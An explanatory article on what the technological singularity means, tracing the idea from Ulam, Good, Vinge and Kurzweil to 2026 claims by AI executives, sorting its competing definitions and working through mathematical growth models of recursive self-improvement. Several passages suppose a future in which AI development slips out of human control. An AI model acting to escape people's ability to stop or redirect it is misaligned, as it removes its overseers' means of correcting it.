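# The technological singularity: what it means and when it would begin

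## What the singularity is and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by technology. In most versions the technology is artificial intelligence, and the break comes when machines become so capable, or progress becomes so fast, that life as people knew it cannot go on. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the word into print in this sense in 1958. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied it to superhuman intelligence in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a book in 2005. They described different events, and the word still has no agreed meaning.

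This became a practical problem in 2026, when people who run AI companies began to speak of the singularity in the present tense. In May Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference with "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, reported that he chose the words deliberately. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast "We're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By November Elon Musk was posting "Welcome to the Singularity", according to a news item that srmanuel (2026) copied to a web forum in *Welcome to the Singularity*. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, described experts as divided over Altman's claim,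 and in October the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman rejected the idea that AI had crossed such a threshold.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than one might expect. ABC News explained Altman's singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, grants that some systems already do this. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrites its own software and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve proposes better algorithms, including some used to train its own language model. But Klainerman denies that any of them shows a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence without human intervention. AlphaZero would have met a loose reading of the ABC threshold in 2017, while no system has yet met Klainerman's standard. Hassabis seems to have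 meant something else again, since Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) set the "foothills" remark beside a forecast that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could arrive within four years.

### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit. For example, 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows past any number as x shrinks toward zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined.

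Physicists use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole. According to the equations of general relativity, a sufficiently massive star collapses to a point of zero volume and infinite density. An event horizon surrounds that point at some distance, and no light escapes from inside it. Kurzweil used both the point and the horizon as examples in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He added that the horizon has a finite size and that the forces are also finite, however large, anywhere one could measure them. Many later users of the metaphor have dropped this qualification.

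Nobody outside an event horizon can see past it, and nothing that crosses it can come back. The metaphor has been used in both senses. Kurzweil meant the first when he told ACM Ubiquity that "singularity" really refers to the event horizon, beyond which we cannot easily see. Klainerman takes the phrase to mean a point of no return, and reads it that way in Musk's and Altman's 2025 remarks about being on or past the event horizon. These claims are separate because an irreversible process can still be predictable, as a dive is once the diver has left the board.

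### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The historical use of the word goes back to a sentence in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, which looked back on a twenty-five-year friendship with the mathematician, who had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how technology and people's way of life were changing faster and faster, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, he wrote, life could no longer go on in its familiar form. He gave no date and did not mention thinking machines. He also did not make clear which of them had chosen the word, though Kurzweil and others have since printed the sentence as von Neumann's own words. The two may also have had the technical term in mind. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every value instead of heading steadily for infinity.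 The anecdote contributed the idea that acceleration might lead to a limit, after which ordinary life stops.

Von Neumann wrote about machines that build better machines in separate work on self-reproducing automata, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) quote in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. He argued that there is a critical size of "complication" below which a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. Above that size, it can build machines more complex than itself, and the process "can become explosive". Ulam drew no connection to this work in the passage about the singularity.

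The statistician Irving John Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, he wrote, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the sentence with its condition, while Kurzweil used it as an epigraph and left the condition out. Despite this condition, Good opened the article by declaring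 that the survival of man depends on building the machine early.

Good's premises don't fully support his conclusion. If a machine beats every human at every intellectual task, it can presumably design a better machine than its makers could. But the definition doesn't specify how much better that machine would be or how long the next round of design would take, and an explosion depends on both. Much of the later debate about AI takeoff is about estimating those two quantities.

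Vinge combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's word. In an interview excerpted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he said he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, then used the term in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote in *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as impossible to see through as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. His worry came from writing fiction, because a novelist cannot write convincingly about minds cleverer than the novelist's own. Vinge joked that any story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. In 1983 he added a reason for the unpredictability, which was that new ideas would no longer come from us after the transition.

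The 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, is the fuller statement. Vinge took care there to separate himself from von Neumann, who in his view had been thinking of normal progress. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and fast technology without it would bring only a glut of riches. He also listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- computers that "wake up"
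- large networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so close that person and machine count as one superhuman mind
- biological improvement of the human brain

Only one of the four is an AI project in the usual sense, and Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be the easier route.

Kurzweil presented the singularity as the outcome of a long trend. He defined it as "a future period" in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His evidence was a set of exponential curves, above all for computing power, which he expected to keep climbing until they looked vertical. While machines leave humanity behind in Vinge's first route, Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology and become vastly more intelligent, so that only those who had not merged would see a break. He did not keep to one definition,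 however. In a question-and-answer piece in Writings by Ray Kurzweil, the singularity is a threshold, the point at which machines redesign themselves so quickly that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow".

### The loop, the explosion and the takeoff

Four other terms appear in almost every discussion of the singularity, and writers often use them interchangeably. *Recursive self-improvement* is a feedback loop in which AI helps to build an improved version of itself or its successor, which then helps to build the next, whether or not the gains get bigger. An *intelligence explosion* is a loop of this kind in which capability rises faster and faster. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whatever the cause. *Superintelligence* is a level of ability that greatly exceeds that of the best humans in practically every intellectual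 task.

Zhang and colleagues connect three of these ideas, describing recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the intelligence explosion and the singularity as the end state of that process. This is a fair description of Good's scenario, but it is misleading if readers assume that each step necessarily leads to the next.

The loop can run forever without an explosion. Suppose the first AI-designed successor is 50% better than its maker, the next is 25% better, and so on, with each percentage half the one before. Every machine improves on the last, yet ability never reaches 2.5 times its starting level. Zhang and colleagues report that most autonomous self-improvement loops built so far do level off. For example, Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops improving after a few rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine gets further,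 but it relies on benchmarks and evaluation criteria that people set. Self-Refine's plateau is weak evidence about the loop that most people at AI companies have in mind, in which today's models help to train tomorrow's, because Self-Refine leaves the underlying model unchanged.

Growth can also be explosive without reaching a mathematical singularity. Suppose capability doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second, grows eightfold in the third, and so on. After five years it would be about 33,000 times its original level, and after ten about 36 quadrillion times. It would still be finite on every date, with nothing like the gap in 1/x at zero. Kurzweil made the same point about his own forecast, saying that the growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large".

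Recursive self-improvement and a sudden takeoff are also separate ideas. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that a hard (sudden) takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, long the best-known advocate of the hard takeoff view, has come to think that ordinary work by human researchers may produce big enough leaps in AI before any recursive self-improvement begins. The researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts what he calls a slow takeoff, in which progress is continuous at first and very fast later.

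Superintelligence may come before the explosion or after it. In Good's version, a machine that already surpasses every human at everything sets off the explosion. In AISafety.info's version, an AI merely clever enough to build a cleverer one starts the process, which ends in superintelligence. The second version can start with a much less capable system, because an AI could be excellent at AI research and mediocre at many other things. "Greatly exceeds" could also describe either of two kinds of mind that Vinge distinguished in 1993. One is a human-equivalent mind that merely runs very fast, which he called weak superhumanity, and the other is a mind of a different quality. He doubted that a thousand years of thinking at high speed would give a dog any human insight.

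### Four questions to put to any claim

To judge a claim that the singularity is near or has begun, readers need to know, among other things, what the speaker means by the word. AISafety.info, which notes that alignment researchers have largely stopped using the term, says different versions of the idea have emphasized accelerating progress, the self-improvement loop, or the unknowability of minds far above ours. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. A steady yearly doubling of computing power, for example, is relevant to accelerating progress but does not show that AI is designing its successors.

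Accounts of the singularity also differ on what would drive the change. It may be AI systems designing better AI systems, many AI systems interacting with one another, or people working with AI and acting on what it tells them. Which objections are relevant depends on the process. Klainerman argues against a singularity on the grounds that AI does not sustain its own improvement without human direction. This is a serious objection to Good's scenario, but it does not apply to Vinge's third route, because there the superhuman mind is a person and a computer together.

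The date of the singularity also depends on which event counts as its beginning. The candidates so far include the first machine that outdoes people at everything, the first AI able to build a better one, and the moment when unaided humans can no longer follow. These events could be years apart. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 was for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and Kurzweil's 2045 was for a profound transformation of human capability, so they were predicting different events.

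Finally, a reader can ask what evidence would settle the matter, including what would count against it. Altman's podcast remark, as ABC News reported it, included no measurement. Vinge did better in 1993, when he said what to expect if the singularity were not going to happen. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it. Under Klainerman's standard, an observer could also look for a system that keeps improving itself while drawing on nothing from outside except computing resources, power and data.

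## Finding out which meaning a speaker has in mind

In a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the competing meanings of "singularity" into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Several later writers have adopted his division. Each school makes a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

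### Three schools and their strong claims

The accelerating change school holds that change speeds up because people use each generation of technology to build the next. On this view, anyone who expects the coming decades to bring only as much change as the last few expects too little. The school's strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as artificial intelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky put Kurzweil in this school.

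He put Vinge in the event horizon school. Its core claim is that all technology so far has come from human brains, so a world with smarter minds will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do would require being at least as intelligent as that mind.

The intelligence explosion school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, takes Good's feedback loop as its core claim but does not limit it to machines, since people with brain implants could design better implants. In the strong version, the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. With an average of 0.9, the chain would die out after about ten improvements in all, while with 1.1 the fiftieth round alone would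 bring more than a hundred.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This assumes that people today can foresee what superhuman minds will do, which the event horizon rules out. It also assumes that progress will stay on the old curve, whereas an intelligence explosion would make it much faster. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out, because predicting that a runaway loop will surge to the limits of physics means knowing something definite about what happens beyond the horizon.

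These conflicts concern what happens after the break. A forecaster can predict when the horizon will arrive and also hold, without contradiction, that nobody can see past it. Vinge did both in 1993, basing his window of 2005 to 2030 largely on the steady trend in computer hardware. Kurzweil's dates are harder to defend. In the chapter that The Kurzweil Library reproduces, he expected computers to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s but put the singularity in 2045. If the strong explosion claim is right, machines would be improving faster than his curves predict long before then.

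### Whether anyone can see past the horizon

Vinge's doubts about writing minds cleverer than his own came partly from a story he failed to write. In a passage that Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes, he recalled trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down at such a point and "new models must be applied". In his 1993 essay, he put it more starkly, describing the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

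Chess is a counterexample to the strong claim. A person who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict every move, but they knew that it would play to win. Arbital describes an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn an observer gives every legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs. But the observer expects very different results, because a surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

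Chess is an easy case because everyone knows what counts as winning, whereas a superintelligence might have goals that nobody knows. Arbital's answer is that people could still recognize good engineering. If they found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, even if they didn't know what the power was for. Hal Finney made a more modest version of the argument in a mailing-list debate preserved as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it treats them as large animals to avoid, and this works fairly well. Finney suggested that people might predict posthuman minds at that level.

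In the same debate, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This position is much closer to the core claim than to the strong one. Robin Hanson, an economist who had tried to focus the debate on Vinge's concept, replied with some exasperation that it seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. In another message that month, Vinge also conceded that a person who became greater than human would see something more properly called a horizon than a singularity. So whether the future is unforeseeable depends on who is trying to foresee it. Kurzweil, who expects people to enhance themselves, wrote that he found it difficult, "although not impossible", to look beyond the event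 horizon.

### Authors who belong to several schools

An author's name is a poor guide to the meaning, because one work can contain several. Vinge's 1993 essay also describes the feedback loop in which greater-than-human minds speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reads the passage as a restatement of Good's intelligence explosion. The history paper *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) finds constant acceleration in the essay as well, along with a third driver, the human desire for competitive advantage, which belongs to none of the schools.

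Kurzweil also combines several meanings of the singularity. He defines it as a period of irreversible change, which fits the accelerating-change meaning. It starts when people merge with machines, and this merger eventually makes most of the intelligence in what he still calls human civilization non-biological. But his principles of the singularity also include a cycle in which machine intelligence improves its own design faster and faster, and he borrows the event horizon as a metaphor. A speaker who cites Kurzweil could mean accelerating change, the merger of people and machines, or machine self-improvement.

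Later writers also mix the meanings. Klainerman presents recursive self-improvement as the mechanism behind Vinge's 1983 prediction. But in the original *Omni* text, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes at length, Vinge wrote that the exact means of speeding up the evolution of intelligence, whether silicon or DNA, "cannot yet be predicted – and is not important".

A speaker's background is sometimes a better clue. People on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, mostly use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers does too, and calls this the core sense in *The Singularity* (2010). He separates it from a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences) and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

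Amnon Eden, who co-edited a volume of essays on the subject, thinks these meanings differ less than they seem to. He writes in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of the century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This fits Vinge's and Kurzweil's accounts well enough, but it holds in general only if some other accounts are not counted as careful. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence grows at a constant rate and passes the human level without accelerating. Hanson's economic singularity doesn't need superintelligence. Eden also says that the word covers two "very different" scenarios, superintelligent machines and superintelligent people, and that confusing them has done much to muddle the debate.

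### Meanings outside the three schools

Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature:

- *Accelerating change:* exponential or faster growth in technology, with economic and social change to match.
- *Self-improving technology:* better technology lets people develop the next technology sooner.
- *Intelligence explosion:* smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop.
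- *Emergence of superintelligence:* minds smarter than human ones come into existence, at whatever speed.
- *Prediction horizon:* people can no longer foresee the future from what they know now.
- *Phase transition:* the world shifts to a new form of organization, for instance one in which artificial minds succeed humanity.
- *Complexity disaster:* growing interconnection brings growing rewards and growing instability, until a crisis changes the dynamics.
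- *Inflexion point:* growth is at its fastest and starts to slow down.
- *Infinite progress:* the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date.

If a speaker means the inflexion point, the singularity is the moment when acceleration ends, which reverses the usual picture. This definition can produce definite claims, although Yudkowsky dismissed it as offering no argument. Sandberg cites a model by D. J. LePoire that fits an S-shaped curve centred on 1925 to the history of physics, which would place the singularity in physics about a century ago.

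Many people who first hear the word "singularity" think of infinite progress, a mathematical blow-up. Sandberg writes that "few, if any" find this plausible, and complains that critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume this is what everyone means. Some authors do model infinite progress, and the next section covers their growth equations. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The label "weak" can mislead, since even that event would be an upheaval by any ordinary standard.

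Hanson means a jump to a faster mode of economic growth, which an economist could measure. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he compared it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which would make it at least the third such jump, and suggested that machine intelligence "on a human level, if not higher" could bring it about. According to Sandberg, Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three modes of steady exponential growth, in which output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Econlib (2008) quotes his inference that another such jump would speed growth up between 60- and 250-fold, and that the world economy, which now doubles in about 15 years, would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". That range does not quite fit a 15-year doubling time,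 which would shrink to between three weeks and three months, but it does match the 6.3 years of the earlier fit.

Some people use the word for radical technological change that doesn't involve AI. Transpolitica notes that at Singularity University, which has taught courses on "exponential technology" since 2008, "singularity" roughly means the rapid disruption that follows when a new technology becomes more useful than the old one, as digital photography did. In the 1998 debate, John Clark named nanotechnology, and perhaps quantum computers, as other paths to the singularity. Damien Sullivan argued that much of what the others were waiting for had already happened. He said companies and markets already link people into something that makes products no single mind can grasp, and he had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747.

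Sandberg's list of nine meanings has no separate entry for loss of control, although that meaning is common in current usage. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the singularity as the turn after which AI development is "out of human control and hard to predict". Either condition could hold without the other, as with the tides, which people can predict very well but cannot control.

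### How to tell the meanings apart

A speaker who doesn't define the singularity will usually still mention something that is going to change, which is a good first clue to the meaning. It may be computing power, the gap between machine and human ability, the speed at which AI improves, world output, or people's power to predict or control events. The choice can matter a lot even within one author's work. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the rate of paradigm shifts, meaning fundamental changes of technical approach, was doubling every decade. At that pace, the rate in 2045 would be about 23 times that of 2000. He also wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which would multiply it by about 35 trillion over the same 45 years. Kurzweil described growth rates before mid-century as "essentially vertical", which is hard to say of a 23-fold speed-up, large as that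 would be.

The meanings also differ in what drives the change. Accelerating change can come from technology and commerce as a whole, with people in charge throughout. An intelligence explosion needs minds that improve minds, whether machines or enhanced people. A jump in economic growth could come from machines no smarter than people, provided they are cheap and factories can make them quickly.

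The speaker may also mean either a moment or a period. Vinge called the singularity an event and thought its consequences might unfold in "a month or two (or a day or two)", while Kurzweil called it a period. Eden found accounts that ranged from a few hours to several decades. Sandberg also distinguishes a local singularity, in which a single system or small group shoots ahead, from a global one, in which the whole economy does. A local singularity might take place inside one laboratory while national statistics looked normal.

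The most revealing question to ask a speaker is what observation would show the claim to be false. Historical data on growth can count for or against accelerating change. Sandberg points out that such data probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither depends on a process that is already under way. The strong claim of an intelligence explosion would be in doubt if each generation of AI did more of the work of building the next and the gains still shrank. The strong event horizon claim would fail if people kept making good forecasts after superhuman minds had arrived. Vinge's milder version, that progress would be less understandable than before, is much harder to refute.

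These questions also help identify which meaning a critic is rejecting. Yudkowsky complained of people who knew none of the three theses and were rejecting a fourth meaning. He named it "Apocalyptism" and described it as crazy nerds believing that some unspecified huge thing is going to happen. Refuting that belief does not refute claims about the singularity in its other meanings.

### "The singularity will come by 2045"

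The date is Kurzweil's, but people repeat it with every meaning of "singularity". The following would show whether the sentence is true under each of the main meanings.

| Meaning | True if, by the end of 2045, | False if, at that date, |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | technology changes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and human life has changed for good | unenhanced people still keep up |
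| Event horizon | superhuman minds exist and people cannot foresee what they will bring about | no such minds exist, or people still forecast the results fairly well |
| Intelligence explosion | AI systems or enhanced people have produced better and better successors at a rising rate | no such run of successors has occurred, or the gains shrank from the start |
| Superintelligence | machines greatly exceed the best people in practically every intellectual task | people still match them in many tasks |
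| Loss of control | people can no longer stop or redirect AI development | they still can |
| Faster growth mode | the world economy doubles every few weeks or months | it still takes years to double |
| Mathematical blow-up | some quantity has become infinite | every quantity is still finite |
| Disruption by any technology | a new technology has overturned an established industry | no industry has changed in this way |

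Readers can judge the last two rows without waiting until 2045. Chalmers notes that if energy is finite, speed and intelligence cannot keep increasing without limit, so the blow-up is false for any date. Disruption is already true, as it has happened to the makers of photographic film. Accelerating change could remain unsettled even in 2045, because Kurzweil's definition requires an irreversible transformation, and an observer could see that life had changed without being able to tell whether it might change back.

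By the end of 2045, machines might far outdo people at every intellectual task, even though each generation had improved on the last by less than the one before. The world economy might be doubling every five years, and governments might still be able to halt a training run when they chose to. In that case, the singularity would have happened if the word means superintelligence, but not if it means an intelligence explosion or loss of control. It would not have happened in Hanson's sense of a new growth mode either, since the economy would have sped up only threefold. Whether it had happened in the event horizon sense would depend on how accurate people's forecasts were. Two people who had taken opposite sides of a bet on "the singularity" in 2026 could therefore both claim to have won.

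In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson treated the singularity as a switch to a mode of growth in which only the world's total wealth limits investment. Sandberg reports that Hanson expected it "near the year 2150".

In one more reading, narrower than any in the table, the singularity is the point when a $1,000 computer matches all human brains put together. Transpolitica describes a common argument that puts this around 2045 by extending the growth in the number of transistors that $1,000 will buy. It points out flaws in this argument, including that miniaturization has slowed and that software does not improve along a simple exponential curve. Even if the extrapolation were exactly right, it would show only that somebody could buy the computer. Whether any of the first six rows of the table came true would depend on what people, or the machines, then did with it.

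## Telling fast growth from a mathematical singularity

Authors who model infinite progress usually start from one equation, in which the speed of AI progress depends on how capable AI already is:

dA/dt = k × Aᵖ

A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p gives the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, dA/dt rises by a factor of 2^p.

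If p is 0, capability has no effect on speed and A rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, better AI speeds up progress less than proportionally, so growth is faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. If p is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, growth is singular, meaning that the percentage keeps rising and the curve (a hyperbola) reaches infinity at a finite date.

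The difference takes a while to show. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.8 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

After half a year the singular curve is only 4% above the exponential, and few measures of AI are precise enough to distinguish the two. Most of the growth in the p = 2 curve comes at the very end. It passes 100 about a week before the two years are up, and 1,000 about 18 hours before.

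With this starting point, the blow-up comes after 2/(p − 1) years, which is 20 years for p = 1.1 and 200 years for p = 1.01. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) generalize this in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, where the formula gives the latest possible blow-up date for any process that always grows at least as fast as the equation requires. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) wrote in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that he was surprised an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He found that as p falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future "but never actually goes away".

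Many recent models derive p from the economics of research. Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If λ measures the return on extra researchers and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, p is 1 + λ − β. This assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that more efficient AI amounts to more researchers. Suppose λ is 0.5, meaning that four times as many researchers get twice as much done. With β at 0.3, p is 1.2 and the example above blows up after ten years. With β at 0.7, p is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. The outcome depends on whether λ/β, called the returns ratio, exceeds 1. The next section covers attempts to estimate this ratio. It is usually written as r, but some papers use r for the exponent p, so the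 letter can mean either.

### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, faster-than-exponential growth always ends in a blow-up. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is a side effect of using a power of A. He let the speed of progress be any function of capability and found how long capability would take to reach infinity by adding up the time needed for each small gain. There is a singularity if and only if this total is finite.

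In the p = 2 example, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If progress instead runs at the rate A log A, doublings still get shorter, but their lengths shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, so capability is finite on every date even though it eventually overtakes every exponential.

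A process that starts at exactly 1 would never grow under this rule, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Moravec therefore used A(1 + log A). With k at 0.5, capability reaches 1.33 after half a year, 4.3 after 1.8 years, 5.6 after two years, about 72,000 after five and about 10^64 after ten. At half a year, this curve matches the p = 2 curve to two decimal places, but only the p = 2 curve becomes infinite, eighteen months later.

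Kurzweil had proposed the A log A form in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge. According to Sandberg, he reasoned that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, and multiplying by the number of users gives the other factor. Ord arrived at the same form by imagining AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as their total number grows. Kurzweil also had a more basic reason to prefer this form, since he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

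Sandberg doubts that the singularity is so easy to avoid. Another of Kurzweil's models assumes that computing resources grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg points out that if more knowledge also brought more resources, even slightly, the singularity would return. Moravec found the A log A form just as sensitive to small changes, since squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back.

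*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), says that only hyperbolic growth leads to a mathematical singularity. This is a little too narrow, because growth at the rate A(log A)² also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that such growth outruns every hyperbola.

### Progress in steps

Smooth equations assume that every gain feeds back instantly, but an AI lab has to build a system before it can use that system to build the next. Without this delay, Ord would regard growth between exponential and singular as a curiosity. He compares the feedback to the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to cross the gap. For AI, a step may take months or years.

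Suppose each step round the loop raises capability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If capability instead grew continuously at a rate equal to its square, it would reach infinity after one unit of time. The stepwise version never does if each step takes a fixed time, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite total. It could reach infinity by some date only if it completed infinitely many steps before then.

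This makes the generation time, the time that one trip round the loop takes, the crucial quantity. Ord proves that a stepwise process has a singularity if it meets two conditions, and only then:

- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradox about covering infinitely many ever shorter distances.
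- The gains, however small, add up without limit.

Failing either condition rules out a singularity, however easily the other is met. Suppose the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. Their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. If the nth round is slightly shorter, taking one year divided by n to the power 1.01, the rounds take about 101 years in total. Capability then reaches infinity by that date even if the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

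Doubling time, a more familiar statistic, can wrongly suggest a singularity here. If each round in the squaring example takes a year, the average doubling time falls from a year in the first round to 67 days in the fourth and 34 days in the fifth. With a fixed generation time, the quantity remains finite at every date, even though its doubling time keeps falling towards zero.

Labs don't work in neat generations. They start on the next model before the last is finished, and they make small improvements all the time. Ord covers this case with an equation in which the speed of progress depends on AI's capability some months earlier. If the delay is fixed, there is still no singularity, because progress over the next few months depends only on levels that AI has already reached, and those are finite.

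### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published an early model of the loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and reasoned that it would halve every two years once AI had doubled the effective number of computer scientists. Cheaper machines would then add more artificial scientists, who would make machines cheaper still.

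In Solomonoff's equations, any steady spending on machines makes the computer science community's capacity infinite within a finite time. If a year's budget, at starting prices, would buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, this happens after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Solomonoff wrote that such results in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations", and in the eleven-year case he expected capacity to grow at least a hundredfold rather than become infinite. He also recognized that the result depended on computing costs continuing to fall, which had so far required radically new technologies.

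Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed and that computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed. In his model, speed also becomes infinite in a finite time, though for a while beforehand its growth "might be mistaken for exponential". He thought the multiplying effect was too optimistic, since new discoveries often replace old ones instead of adding to them. When he weakened it, the model still produced a singularity until he made speed simply proportional to knowledge.

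Ord reduces Solomonoff's idea to a series of doublings. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. Digital researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, with infinite speed by year 4. A restricted version sets a minimum of three months per doubling, because people or machines still have to manufacture chips, run experiments and train models.

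| Year | No floor | Three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 2× |
| 3 | 4× | 4× |
| 3.5 | 8× | 8× |
| 3.75 | 16× | 16× |
| 4 | infinite | 32× |
| 5 | – | 512× |
| 6 | – | 8,192× |

The two versions are identical for three years and nine months. After that, every doubling in the second version takes three months, so growth is an ordinary exponential, with a 16-fold gain each year. By year 10, computing speed would be about 537 million times what it was at the start, but it would not become infinite at any date.

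If generation time has a floor, the shape of growth depends on how much each round adds. A fixed percentage eventually produces exponential growth, and a fixed amount eventually produces linear growth. If the percentage rises from round to round, growth is faster than exponential but still finite at any given time.

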